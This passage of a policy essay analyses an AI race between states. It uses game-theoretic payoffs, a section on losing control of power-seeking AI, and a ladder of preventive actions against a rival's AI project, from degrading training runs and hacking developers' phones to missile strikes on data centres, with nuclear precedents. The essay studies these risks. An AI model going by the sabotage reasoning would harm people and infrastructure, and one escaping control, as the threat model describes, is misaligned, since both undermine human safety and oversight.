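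Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about trust. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could start a war, end in loss of control or destroy democracy in the winning country. Informed states would then prefer mutual restraint to winning. In their example, on the reading that fits their description of the game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If t is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). Holding back is better whenever t is above one ninth, so a state could think its rival 88 percent likely to race and still do better by holding back.

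That figure depends on invented payoffs, and it measures a different kind of trust. In Katzke and Futerman's model, the states agree that nobody will build superintelligence, and each has to trust the other not to build it secretly. If the agreement works, no state becomes strong enough to withhold a promised share. Under a settlement that lets the leader go ahead, the follower must also trust the leader to share the benefits afterwards, when inspection and enforcement may no longer be possible.

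Fudenberg and Koh explain why a larger danger can discourage a race. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees the other's progress. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the companies may either race or pace themselves. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

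For example, suppose that each company's profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 4 percent if both kept pace with safety. Both do better by keeping pace with safety if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above about 6 percent a year. The states in Tan's model ignore the same kind of danger because each expects its rival to deploy regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so one company's restraint can give the other a reason for restraint. This works less well if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

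### Losing control of the AI

A race can also end with no human winner. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time to learn how to control the systems, draws money and people away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes rivals less willing to cooperate on safety. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Katzke and Futerman point out that the assumptions behind the race imply an even greater danger. An AI that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of, and the sudden progress needed for such a lead would leave very little time for safety work.

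A settlement doesn't remove the danger of losing control of the AI, since the leader may still build it, so the follower's choice depends on how much racing adds to that danger. In the earlier example of a race at known even odds, the race is worth 4.61 and the settlement 3.41. Suppose that the highest credible chance of losing control is 15 percent in a race and 5 percent under the settlement. If losing control is no worse for the follower than losing to its rival, the race is worth 3.91 and the settlement 3.24, so the follower still races. It would keep racing until the risk from racing passed about 30 percent.

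On these figures, the follower settles if losing control is worse than losing the race by more than 6.8 units of utility, about three-quarters of the difference between losing and winning. Most people would say that human extinction is much worse than defeat, but a government that thinks only of its own survival may disagree. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

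Katzke and Futerman give an example of such reasoning, in which the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It therefore goes ahead, despite risking everyone's survival. The example treats the 20 percent chance as fixed. If American restraint made China less eager to build superintelligence, and the figure fell below 10 percent, the same government would hold back.

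## Sabotage and strikes as the preventive action

A follower that can't win the race may still be able to stop the leader from winning. It could corrupt the leader's training runs, cut the power to its data centres or bomb them. These attacks differ greatly in cost and danger, so an argument that justifies one may not justify the others.

### From covert sabotage to war

Preventive action differs from a *pre-emptive* attack, in which a state expects its rival to attack very soon and wants to strike first. Levy, in *Preventive War*, points out that a state that pre-empts doesn't want a war but thinks one is coming anyway, while a state that acts preventively chooses one. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually isn't. A follower that attacks because the leader might break a promise in five years is acting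 preventively, even if it sincerely calls the attack self-defence.

Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for military force and treats covert action as an alternative. Mueller defines preventive attack more loosely, to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. The targets could be laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, AI models or the people who build and finance them.

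Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arrange the options as a ladder:

| Step | Examples | Could the attacker hide its role? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Usually |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant, deleting code | Sometimes |
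| Strike | Missiles against data centres or power plants | Hardly ever |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to other assets | No |

The right-hand column is only a rough guide, but it matters a lot to the follower. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, whereas a quieter attack might never be traced. But an attack small enough to hide may also do too little damage to be worthwhile.

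### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use this ladder mainly as a threat. If every great power knows that its rivals will disable any project aimed at dominance, each should be deterred from starting one. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation.

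They think this is already the default situation. A rival's superintelligence project threatens other states whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control and uses it against them, so those states have a reason to stop it. Sabotage should also be fairly easy. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help hide sabotage, and an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Protection is much harder. No state can currently defend data centres above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

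To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, to build large data centres far from cities, and to develop better cyberattacks so that nobody has to use missiles. They also want inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was building a forbidden model.

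Under this proposal, the leader would never become dominant, so the follower would not have to trust a dominant leader. The leader would still have something to fear, which would make its promise to share benefits more likely to be self-enforcing. But the leader has to believe that the follower would carry out its threat to attack. If attacking would leave the follower worse off than waiting, a well-informed leader will probably ignore the threat.

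### Objections to the threat and replies

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives his own probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack (about 60 percent).
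- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The probabilities are one analyst's guesses, and lowering or raising them all by ten points would change the result to 15 or 39 percent.

The second claim attracts most of the criticism. Unlike a nuclear launch, AI development has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable, so the leader could add computing power a little at a time and never give the follower a clear reason to act. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Delaney adds that the follower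 could begin with small cyberattacks, which would show the leader where the limits were.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind wouldn't require hitting them all, because it is aimed at one very large project, and they expect cyberattacks to be enough. Delaney adds that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. Sabotage is a serious threat to a single huge training run but a much weaker one to progress spread over many companies and sites, so which side is right depends on how the most advanced AI is built.

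Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could still retaliate if the other struck first. Under MAIM, each side is supposed to be ready to strike first on the basis of uncertain intelligence about the other's progress. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Inspections would help, but with good inspections, the side that is behind would also have less need to threaten sabotage.

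He would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make those programmes harder to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither side could gain complete dominance at a single moment. If he is right, the follower has less to fear from a breach and more time to respond. But if progress is sudden, his advice would leave the follower with few options.

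Retaliation in kind may not restrain a follower much either. A state that is behind has less AI to lose, and Mueller compares such an exchange to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. But he also suggests that China might not want to attack. It could let the United States develop AGI, copy the results through espionage and hope to make better use of them. Sabotage would then delay the technology China planned to copy.

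States might also use force to uphold a treaty. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published a draft agreement that would halt the development of superintelligence and allow members to act against a country that tried to build it. Members would agree beforehand on what was forbidden, and a state could avoid attack by complying. If a follower fears that the leader will later break a promise to share AI's benefits, the leader can't avoid attack in this way, because it can't prove today what it will want once it is dominant.

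### When nobody knows what a war would cost

In the earlier example, a follower that uses the maxmin rule attacks, because it would lose 30 in a conflict, while waiting means, at worst, a 40 percent chance of losing 100. But the example assumes that the loss from a conflict is known, although a war over superintelligence would be at least as unfamiliar as a dominant leader breaking its promise.

Suppose that a strike costs the follower 20 in lost forces, trade and goodwill, and that it might also start a general war costing a further 500. The follower can't narrow the chance of a general war to less than the range from 2 to 20 percent. Its expected loss from attacking is then between

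- 20 + 0.02 × 500 = 30, and
- 20 + 0.2 × 500 = 120.

The worst expected loss from attacking is now three times the worst expected loss from waiting, so the maxmin rule favours waiting. Under this rule, the follower should attack only if it can rule out a chance of general war above 4 percent. If it has too little evidence to rule out a 40 percent chance of a breach, it will struggle to rule out a 5 percent chance of escalation to general war.

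The result depends on how bad the follower thinks a general war would be. A loss of 500 makes it five times as bad as subordination, which seems reasonable if the leader has a large nuclear arsenal. If the follower thought a general war only as bad as subordination, its worst expected loss from attacking would be 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, the same as from waiting. Mueller expects great-power wars to remain the easiest to deter, because they would so obviously do great damage.

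### When the attack might fail

So far the attack has always removed the danger. In reality the leader might have a second data centre, a backup of the model or enough spare chips to carry on. Let s be the chance that the attack succeeds, meaning that it permanently ends the danger of a breach. If it fails, suppose that the danger is the same as before. The follower's worst expected losses are then:

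- Waiting: q_hi·V
- Attacking: c + (1 − s)·q_hi·V

The follower pays the cost of the conflict, c, in either case, and still faces the leader if the attack fails. Attacking is better when

s·q_hi·V > c

With q_hi at 40 percent, V at 100 and c at 30, s must be above 75 percent for the follower to attack. If the follower thinks the attack has between a 50 and a 90 percent chance of working, it should wait under the maxmin rule, even if it is certain that conflict would cost no more than 30.

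Covert sabotage passes this test much more easily because the follower can expect to lose so little by it. Suppose the follower loses 1 by carrying out an operation and another 60 if the leader traces it and retaliates. With a 5 percent chance of being traced, the expected loss is 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4, and the operation is worthwhile if it has more than a 10 percent chance of success. If the chance of being traced could be as high as 40 percent, the expected loss is 25 at worst, and the required chance of success rises to about 63 percent. The case for preventive action is therefore strongest when the leader almost certainly can't trace the operation.

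That still assumes that a failed attack doesn't change the leader's intentions. A leader that discovers the attempt might decide that it can't safely leave the follower alone. If failure raises the probability of a breach to q′, attacking is better only when

c + (1 − s)·q′·V < q_hi·V

The table gives the chance of success above which an attack is worthwhile, with q_hi at 40 percent and V at 100:

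| Breach probability after a failed attack | Strike costing 30 | Sabotage costing 25 | Sabotage costing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (unchanged) | 75% | 63% | 10% |
| 60% | 83% | 75% | 40% |
| 80% | 88% | 81% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% | 64% |

A more hostile leader makes little difference to the case for a strike, which needed a high chance of success anyway. However, it raises the chance of success that low-risk sabotage needs from one in ten to better than even. The last two rows are rather unlikely to apply to low-risk sabotage, because a leader that never finds out who attacked it has no new reason to punish the follower. But a failed operation leaves evidence, and a leader that later gains superintelligence might be very good at investigating past attacks.

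A promised share also makes an attack less attractive if the follower would lose the share by attacking. If the attack is certain to succeed, a share worth about 17 is enough to make the follower wait. If the lowest credible chance of success is 90 percent, and failure leaves the leader no more hostile than before, a share worth 10 is enough.

Covert sabotage complicates the settlement, because a follower could sign it, collect its share of the benefits and sabotage the leader anyway. A leader that suspected this would have less reason to share them.

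### Why the leader may be likelier to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined these pressures for RAND. They assume that AGI can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and ask when it would tempt states to go to war. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in their framework. All four have counterparts in the follower's calculation:

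- **The expected shift in the balance of power.** A larger shift that leaves the follower more exposed raises V, the loss from exploitation.
- **How effective an attack would be.** This is s, the chance that it ends the danger.
- **What an attack would cost.** This is c, including the risk of escalation.
- **Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.** The rival might start a war once it is stronger, or make excessive demands. This raises q, the probability of a breach.

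Burdette and Demelash then examine three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to preventive war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

That ranking counts against the argument for preventive action, which is made from the follower's point of view. A follower that wants to stop the leader has to act before anyone knows what AGI can do, and against a state that is already stronger. A leader that has AGI knows what it would lose by sharing it, and may have better weapons and better defences against retaliation. Levy observes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is growing. He counts Japan's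 1941 attack on the United States, which ended in disaster for Japan, as an important exception.

A follower therefore has to consider that it could be the target of a preventive attack. If it keeps its researchers and computers under a settlement so that it could resume the race after a breach, the leader may see that programme as a threat to its monopoly and sabotage it. Keeping the programme could then make a breach more likely, unless the settlement clearly specifies what the follower may keep and lets the leader verify this.

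The risk of a preventive attack depends as much on leaders' expectations as on the technology. According to Clark's description of the study, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring rapid change, explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark notes that explaining the power of AGI to political leaders could therefore make them more willing to fight over it. Mueller accordingly advises whoever is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, though he admits that AI companies have strong incentives to do so when seeking investors.

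RAND advises lowering the risk by spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres, which would make attacks less effective. This conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if the data centres stay vulnerable. Following this advice would protect the leader from an attack, but a follower that had counted on being able to sabotage the leader would need another reason to trust it.

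### Striking on suspicion

Powell argues that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a preventive war even if both sides can see it coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most such shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rivals could see every investment, the threat of a preventive war would deter the state from making any that would provoke one, and peace would hold.

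A state may be able to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late for rivals to stop it. They know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it has armed. The paper's most surprising result is that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a secret programme would reduce its rival's payoff by V = 100, while a strike would reduce it by c = 30 and end the programme with probability s. The rival has no proof of whether the programme exists.

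1. The rival gains by striking if the chance that a secret programme exists is above c/(sV).
2. If the chance were higher than that, the rival would always strike, and a secret programme would hardly be worth starting.
3. If the chance were lower, the rival would never strike, and a secret programme would be safe.
4. In equilibrium, the chance therefore settles at c/(sV), where the rival is indifferent and strikes only some of the time.

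| Chance that a strike ends a secret programme | Chance that there is a programme when the rival strikes | Share of such strikes that hit an innocent country |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% |

Better strikes deter more countries from starting secret programmes. But they also lower how much suspicion is needed to justify an attack, so a larger share of the remaining attacks are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

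AI makes this problem worse because a data centre is easier to hide than an army, and the same computers can run a customer service department or design weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends both better cyberattacks and more inspections. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, developing the cyberattacks without the inspections would be dangerous.

A follower that uses the maxmin rule would make more of these mistakes. Suppose it can only place the chance of a secret programme between 5 and 40 percent, and a strike is certain to work but would reduce its payoff by 30. Under the rule, it should strike, because the top of the range is above the 30 percent threshold. If the real chance is 10 percent, nine out of ten such strikes would hit a country that had no secret programme.

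### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. The best-studied attack is Israel's air raid on Iraq in June 1981.

Iraq had bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976 and said it was for scientific research. Israel believed it was part of a secret weapons programme. As Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains, Israel also argued that it had to attack before the reactor started operating, because destroying it later could cause a nuclear accident. Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor and other buildings at the site. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back, so c in the follower's calculation was very low.

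The long-term results were much worse. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on several new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite serious inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon a decade later. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

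On this account, the raid delayed one possible route to a bomb and gave Iraq a stronger reason to look for another. Nobody can know whether Saddam Hussein would have started a weapons programme anyway, perhaps with the French reactor and on a faster schedule. But the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a weapon, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq trying. Foreign technicians and inspectors could watch the reactor, but Iraq hid the programme that replaced it.

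The case shows why s should be the chance of ending the danger, not just of destroying the target. Suppose a follower is 90 percent sure it can wreck the leader's main data centres, and 60 percent sure the leader would not then rebuild them. Its chance of lasting success is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent, well below the 75 percent needed for a strike costing 30. Levy likewise argues that if the target can rebuild within a few years, a strike's benefits may be too brief to justify the risk.

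Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar turned out better for the attacker. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), however, describes the strike as a delay that did not eliminate Syria's nuclear ambitions.

Iran's nuclear program has been both sabotaged and bombed. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for attacks on AI projects, secretly damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched much more uranium than before. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and American bombers joined in nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and an American base in Qatar, but the fighting stopped after twelve days.

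The bombing of Iran in June 2025 did heavy damage and did not lead to a wider war, which suggests that the consequences of a strike can be less severe than people fear. It did less to remove uncertainty about Iran's nuclear material. Before the attack, international inspectors had counted about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with them soon after the bombing, and in the following months they could not verify where the uranium was. *Israel's preemptive war*, written during the fighting, warned that the attack might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. That prediction came from a critic of the attack, but a state that has just been bombed does have a stronger reason to want a deterrent.

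The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that the record does not support claims that air strikes always achieve the attacker's goals. Strikes can halt a programme temporarily, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. States with already advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by stepping up their efforts.

A delay could matter more in AI than it did in Iraq. If an intelligence explosion takes only months, stopping the leader for half a year might let the follower catch up or give the two sides time to negotiate. But the leader could also recover faster, because copies of a model can survive in many places, while a bombed reactor has to be rebuilt. The leader's researchers would also still know how they made the model.

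The nuclear record also comes almost entirely from strong states attacking weaker ones that had no nuclear weapons. A follower that attacked the leader in AI would be a weaker state attacking a stronger one, possibly a nuclear power. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, even though China was far weaker and did not yet have a bomb. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and the two countries have not fought a nuclear war.

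## Whether judging by the worst case is reasonable here

If the chance of a breach is between 5 and 40 percent and a strike brings a known loss of 30, a follower attacks under the maxmin rule but waits if it uses the midpoint of the range. The case for attacking therefore depends on whether a reasonable government should use the maxmin rule.

### The case for caution

An insurance company can rely on averages because it sells thousands of policies, but a state that loses its independence has no later chance to make up the loss. Expected utility theory can allow for this by giving subordination a very low utility, but it still needs a probability. A follower that picks 22.5 percent because it lies halfway between 5 and 40 has more or less made the number up. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, similarly criticizes the principle of insufficient reason, which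 treats all possibilities as equally likely when nobody knows the odds. He considers it arbitrary because not knowing the odds is no reason to think they are equal.

The best-known defence of worst-case reasoning comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. As Sunstein explains, Rawls thought it made sense under three conditions, especially when all of them hold:

- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
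- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in something the chooser could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example that meets all three. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should surely take B. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, so you may ignore far-fetched disasters.

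Rawls and Gardiner defended the worst-outcome rule, which philosophers usually call "maximin". The maxmin rule is easier to defend than maximin because it still uses whatever the person following it knows about the odds.

But a follower choosing between a settlement and a strike has no safe option. Either could end in catastrophe, since a strike might lead to a general war. The follower also cares a great deal about the benefits it would give up by attacking. And the odds of a war are no better known than the odds of a breach of the settlement. John Maynard Keynes, whom Sunstein quotes, listed the prospect of a European war among the things whose probability nobody could calculate.

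### Objections to the rule

Some familiar objections to worst-case reasoning have little force against the maxmin rule. Economists complained that Rawls's chooser would have to be infinitely risk-averse, and would turn down near-certain wealth because of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known odds, though he partly accepts it when people know that the chance of disaster is tiny. Maxmin avoids the problem because it weights the loss from a disaster by its probability. If q_hi were 0.05 percent and subordination meant a loss of 100, waiting would have a worst expected loss of 0.05, and no follower would accept a loss of 30 to avoid that.

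Some economists, such as Milton Friedman, denied that unknown probabilities exist, arguing that people's choices show what odds they have in mind. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty. The objection he takes most seriously is that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can usually at least put a risk within a range, such as between 1 and 5 percent. This is a strong objection to the worst-outcome rule, but not to the maxmin rule, which uses such ranges.

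A more serious problem is that maxmin can make information harmful. Suppose the follower is sure that the overall chance of a breach is 25 percent. Waiting has an expected loss of 25, so the follower waits. Inspectors are about to report on the leader's data centres, and a pass and a fail are equally likely. The follower doesn't know how to read the result, because a pass could mean that the leader is honest or good at hiding things. After a pass, the follower would put the chance of a breach anywhere from 10 to 40 percent. The chances after a pass and after a fail have to average 25 percent, so the range after a fail would be the same.

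Under the maxmin rule, the follower would now attack after either result, because the worst expected loss from waiting is 40, compared with 30 from attacking. Yet it would wait if it never opened the report. It would even accept an extra loss of up to 5 to have the report destroyed.

The follower could avoid this by making a plan beforehand and sticking to it, which governments find difficult. Or it could allow for the worst reading of both results from the start, which a version of the rule by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider requires. Its range would then be 10 to 40 percent before the inspection too, and its choices would be consistent, but only because it would attack straight away.

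Supporters of maxmin sometimes point out that sensible people prefer known odds, as in Ellsberg's urns. The evidence for this is weaker than it once seemed. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) report experiments in California in which people's choices fitted expected utility theory as well when the odds were unknown as when they were known. Individuals differed considerably, and rival theories had more room to explain choices when the odds were unknown. Even a clear preference for known odds among students in a laboratory wouldn't justify a government in starting a war.

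Other cautious rules also lead to different choices from maxmin. One is to minimize the largest possible *regret*, which is the difference between an option's expected loss and that of the best option available. Waiting has a regret of 10 if the chance of a breach is 40 percent, while attacking has a regret of 25 if the chance is 5 percent. A follower using this rule should therefore wait.

Theorists haven't agreed on which decision rule is best. Earlier proofs showed that certain precise versions of the precautionary principle, which gives priority to avoiding the worst outcomes, conflict with other standards of good decision-making. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends these proofs to cases with unknown probabilities, where some defenders had thought the principle avoided such conflicts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it is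 far from clear which rule is most rational when information is lacking and the stakes are high.

### Kavka's nuclear choice

Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that the right response to a possible catastrophe may depend on whether people can assign numerical probabilities, can only compare likelihoods, or can do neither. In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka analysed a case in which people can only compare likelihoods. A superpower must choose between keeping its nuclear deterrent, which carries a smaller risk of a graver disaster (nuclear war), and disarming alone, which carries a greater risk of a lesser one (domination by its rival). Kavka considered the choice from a utilitarian point of view, counting the harm to everyone and not just to the superpower.

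He called the superpower's predicament *two-dimensional uncertainty*. The superpower has no reliable figures for how likely the outcomes are or how bad they would be, but it is confident that war is both worse and less likely than domination.

Kavka thought that neither expected utility nor the worst-outcome rule could plausibly handle this choice between deterrence and disarmament. Invented figures show the difficulty with expected utility. Suppose the harm of nuclear war is 500 and that of domination is 100, war is 2 to 10 percent likely under deterrence, and domination is 15 to 40 percent likely after disarmament. The expected harm is then 10 to 50 for deterrence and 15 to 40 for disarmament. Either option can come out better, depending on which probabilities are chosen from these ranges, and the harm scores are guesses too.

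The worst-outcome rule can be applied without figures, but it ignores what little the superpower knows about the odds. If war can happen only under deterrence, the rule favours disarmament even if war has one chance in a million and domination is certain. If war is possible under both policies, the rule rates them equally.

The maxmin rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published later, has much the same defect here. Suppose the superpower knows only that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. War could still be 99 percent likely if domination were certain. Under the least favourable probabilities, deterrence loses nearly 500 and disarmament loses 100, so the maxmin rule favours disarmament. The comparison is useless because the rule uses the worst probabilities for each option separately.

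Kavka proposed the *disaster avoidance principle* instead. He held that under two-dimensional uncertainty, it is rational to choose the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Deterrence has the smaller chance of ending in a disaster, so he concluded that it was morally permissible.

The idea has some intuitive appeal. A mountaineer might prefer a ridge with a very small chance of a fatal fall to a glacier where climbers quite often lose their feet to frostbite. She doesn't need to know the exact odds or decide how much worse dying would be than losing her feet, because she only wants the best chance of coming home unharmed.

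But the principle assumes that once two outcomes are bad enough to be disasters, it no longer matters how much worse one of them is. Let p_W and L_W be the probability and cost of war under deterrence, and p_D and L_D those of domination after disarmament. Leaving aside all other outcomes, Kavka's principle favours deterrence if p_W < p_D, while expected utility favours it only if

L_W / L_D < p_D / p_W

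If domination is three times as likely as war, expected utility and Kavka's principle both favour deterrence as long as war is less than three times as bad as domination. If war is five times as bad, expected utility favours disarmament, but Kavka's principle still favours deterrence. Kavka could reply that nobody knows these ratios. Still, some people who can't say exactly how much worse a nuclear war would be are quite sure it would be more than three times as bad.

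### How critics answered Kavka

McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, doubts that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. He also points out that this comparison isn't enough, because either policy could lead to either disaster. War remains possible after disarmament, and domination remains possible under deterrence. The figures in this table are invented:

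| Policy | War | Domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Disarmament, lower estimate of domination | 1% | 15% | 16% |
| Disarmament, higher estimate of domination | 1% | 25% | 26% |

On both estimates, domination after disarmament is likelier than war under deterrence, as Kavka assumed. But disarmament is safer than deterrence on the lower estimate and more dangerous on the higher one. Someone who knows only which of the two outcomes is likelier therefore can't tell which policy is more likely to avoid disaster. That knowledge would be enough if war after disarmament were at least as likely as domination under deterrence, but McMahan finds it quite plausible that war after disarmament was less likely.

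Under McMahan's alternative principle, a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely, as long as the increase isn't significantly larger than the decrease and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. He thinks this is at least as plausible as Kavka's. He gives nuclear war extra weight because it could prevent future generations from existing. He accepts that extinction would be unlikely, but argues that even a war that people survived would greatly reduce the number and welfare of those who came later. He also argues that a person may risk their own life for their country partly because they expect others to live on.

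A risk that looks smaller may also add up over time. Rendall (2007) calculates in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* that a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war adds up to more than 50 percent after 69 years. People living today may benefit from deterrence while their descendants suffer the war. Whether deterrence has the lower chance of disaster therefore depends on how far ahead one looks.

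### Kavka's principle and the follower

A follower considering a strike on the leader faces a choice much like Kavka's. The graver disaster is a general war, and the lesser one is subordination after a breach. Suppose a strike has a 10 percent chance of starting a general war, and a settlement has a 30 percent chance of ending in a breach. If the strike were certain to succeed, Kavka's principle would favour it, even if a general war were a hundred times as bad as subordination.

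If the strike fails without starting a general war, the follower can still be subordinated. With s as the chance of success, the chance of either disaster after a strike is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − s) × 0.3

This is below 30 percent whenever s is above 26 percent. If a failed strike raised the chance of a breach to 60 percent, s would have to be above 63 percent. In the earlier example, maxmin required 75 percent when striking meant a loss of 30. So a follower that switched from maxmin to Kavka's principle might become more willing to attack.

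In practice, the follower would have trouble applying the principle. It put the chance of a general war at 2 to 20 percent and the chance of a breach at 5 to 40 percent, so it can't be confident which is more likely. McMahan's point about the other two outcomes is a bigger problem, because the order of the probabilities decides the question only if a general war under the settlement is at least as likely as subordination after a strike. With a strike that often fails, the reverse seems much more plausible, and the follower would then need the actual probabilities, which it was assumed not to know.

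The follower also has to decide what counts as a disaster. It loses 30 even in a limited conflict, nearly a third of what it loses in subordination. If that loss also counts as a disaster, attacking makes disaster certain, and Kavka's principle favours the settlement.

McMahan's principle isn't decisive either. If the strike had a 75 percent chance of success, the follower would face about a 7 percent chance of subordination after striking. If the follower settled instead, it would avoid a 10 percent chance of general war but raise its chance of subordination by 23 percentage points. That increase is more than twice the decrease in the risk of war, so McMahan's principle wouldn't clearly support the settlement unless he gave up his limit on the increase.

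A settlement looks worse over time because a leader that stays dominant can break its promise in any year, while a strike risks a general war once. If the chance of a breach were 1 percent a year, the cumulative chance would pass 50 percent after 69 years. But if the leader could rebuild every decade, the follower would have to keep striking, and six strikes with a 10 percent chance of war each would carry a 47 percent chance of at least one war.

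Kavka's moral argument gives a follower less support than his principle does. He was defending a threat, and a rival can avoid triggering it by not attacking. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that people may shift a risk onto others if the overall benefits justify it and "actual harm is highly unlikely". He compares this to throwing dynamite out of a window to save oneself, even though it might injure passers-by. Bombing a data centre is almost certain to do harm, and the leader may never have intended to break its promise. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend is closer to what Kavka defended.

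Kavka also judges disasters from the point of view of mankind. A nuclear war would clearly be a disaster for mankind, but a leader that subordinated and ruined one country might not be, unless it went on to dominate everyone. A follower that applies Kavka's principle but counts only its own losses is using it for a purpose he didn't defend.

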